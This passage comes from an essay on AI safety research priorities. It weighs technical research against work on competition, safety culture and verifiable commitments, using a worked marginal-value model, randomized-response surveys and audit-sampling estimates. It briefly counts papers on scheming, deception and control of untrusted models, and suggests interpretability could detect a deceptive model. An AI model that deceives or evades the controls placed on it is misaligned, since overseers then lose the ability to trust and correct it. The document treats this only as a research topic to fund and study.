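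The choice of priorities may also affect the field's credibility with the public. Silva objects that the field claims to protect humanity but ignores harm to Black communities, which none of the 2,182 safety papers mention in their abstracts. People harmed by AI systems today could be important allies in pushing for tougher laws, but they have little reason to support a campaign about competition between frontier developers if it offers them nothing.

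Indirect work can drift until it has little to do with preventing a catastrophe. For example, a programme on safety culture might start with research on whether engineers can stop a dangerous training run and end up offering workshops on teamwork. Hendrycks and Woodside warned of such drift in *Pragmatic AI Safety*, and thought it most likely when the people doing the work don't share its original aim. They wanted researchers and funders who care about catastrophic risk to stay involved and keep checking that the work was still relevant. But this takes time from the people the field can least spare. It is also in tension with hiring outsiders, which takes less away from technical research but makes drift more likely.

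Technical papers can also count as safety research while having only a loose connection to the dangers that justify funding them. Silva found 28 safety papers in total on scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities, biological risk, and methods for controlling untrusted models, the same number as on governance and policy. But interpretability, with 761 papers, might help to detect a deceptive model, so Silva goes too far in concluding that researchers neglect the catastrophes they talk about.

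### Where would ten more researchers do more good?

A worked example can show how these considerations combine. All of its numbers are invented except the size of the technical field, which is the estimate for 2025. Suppose that each time a field doubles in size, its work lowers the chance of catastrophe by 2 percentage points if it succeeds. Returns therefore diminish, because each doubling takes more people than the last. Technical research has a 50 percent chance of succeeding and research on indirect factors only 10 percent, since companies and governments may ignore it. For a field that already has n researchers, the gain from ten more is:

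2 points × chance of success × log₂((n + 10) / n)

For technical research, with n = 600, this gives 2 × 0.5 × 0.024 = 0.024 percentage points. The result for indirect factors depends on how many researchers already work on them.

| Researchers already working on indirect factors | Gain from ten more | Chance of success needed to match technical research |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.200 points | 1.2% |
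| 35 | 0.073 points | 3.3% |
| 60 | 0.044 points | 5.4% |
| 200 | 0.014 points | 17% |

If the headcount is anywhere in the range of 10 to 60 estimated earlier, the ten researchers do more good on indirect factors, even though each project there is five times less likely to succeed. The two options do equal good at a headcount of about 116. If including the missing economists and other social scientists brings the total to 200, the ten would do more good on technical research.

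The size of the field matters this much only because of the assumption of diminishing returns. If every researcher added the same amount, technical research would come out ahead by five to one at any field size. The top row probably overstates the value of work in a very small field, where returns may rise at first.

Someone who thinks companies will almost never act on such research, and puts its chance of success at 1 percent, should choose technical research in every row. The example also treats the ten people as equally good at both kinds of work, which few people are. If AI systems take over much of the technical research, adding ten people to it may help less than the formula implies.

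A funder could improve on this guess fairly cheaply by having someone spend a few months listing the people who study competition, incentives and safety culture in AI, including those in universities, and asking what has come of their work. The findings might affect the decision more than another theoretical argument about priorities would.

### What only research can supply

Much of what people call work on indirect factors is advocacy or policymaking within companies, not research. Advocates press for a measure they already favour, such as a law requiring embedded evaluators. Employees who write a company's release rules decide what it will do. Both can achieve more in a month than a researcher does in a year. The example of ten researchers doesn't apply to them. A campaign, for instance, may gain strength as it grows because politicians notice crowds. Researchers are useful where nobody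 yet knows what to ask for or whether a measure works.

Measuring safety culture is one such problem. Employees may not admit, even in an anonymous survey, that their manager punished someone for raising a concern. Survey researchers have a way round this. Each person privately tosses a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and tells the truth if it lands tails. No single "yes" reveals anything, but the total does:

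Share answering yes = 0.5 + 0.5 × true share

If 60 percent answer yes, the true share is about 20 percent. With 400 employees, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, compared with 4 if they were asked directly and all answered honestly. Researchers would still have to find out which questions predict unsafe conduct.

Designing commitments that rivals can verify is another problem for researchers. Suppose a company promises to run a safety check on every training run but skips it on 20 runs out of 1,000. An evaluator who inspects 50 runs at random has about a 64 percent chance of finding a violation. Inspecting 150 raises that to about 96 percent. These figures hold only if the company's list of runs is complete. Working out how to detect runs left off the list takes technical skill and knowledge of institutions.

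Researchers could also test how much access helps evaluators. A company could plant known faults in its records and systems, then compare how many an embedded team finds with how many a team with limited access finds. Advocates of employee-like access could then cite evidence of what it adds.

One of the experts in the Delphi study suggested that developers form a mutual, an insurance company owned by its customers, and police one another through it. Since each member would help pay for the others' accidents, all would have a reason to inspect the most careless. Before anyone campaigns for this, somebody has to work out whether the members could afford a large claim, what they would have to show each other, and whether competition law would allow it.

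The most useful thing to measure may be how rivals respond when one developer holds back. Arguments about racing depend on this, and nobody has a good estimate. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, its competitors could have slowed down, carried on as before, or hurried to take its customers. A researcher with access to their planned and actual launch dates could begin to find out which they did. One case would prove little, but ten or twenty would give negotiators better evidence than each company's claims about what its rivals would do.
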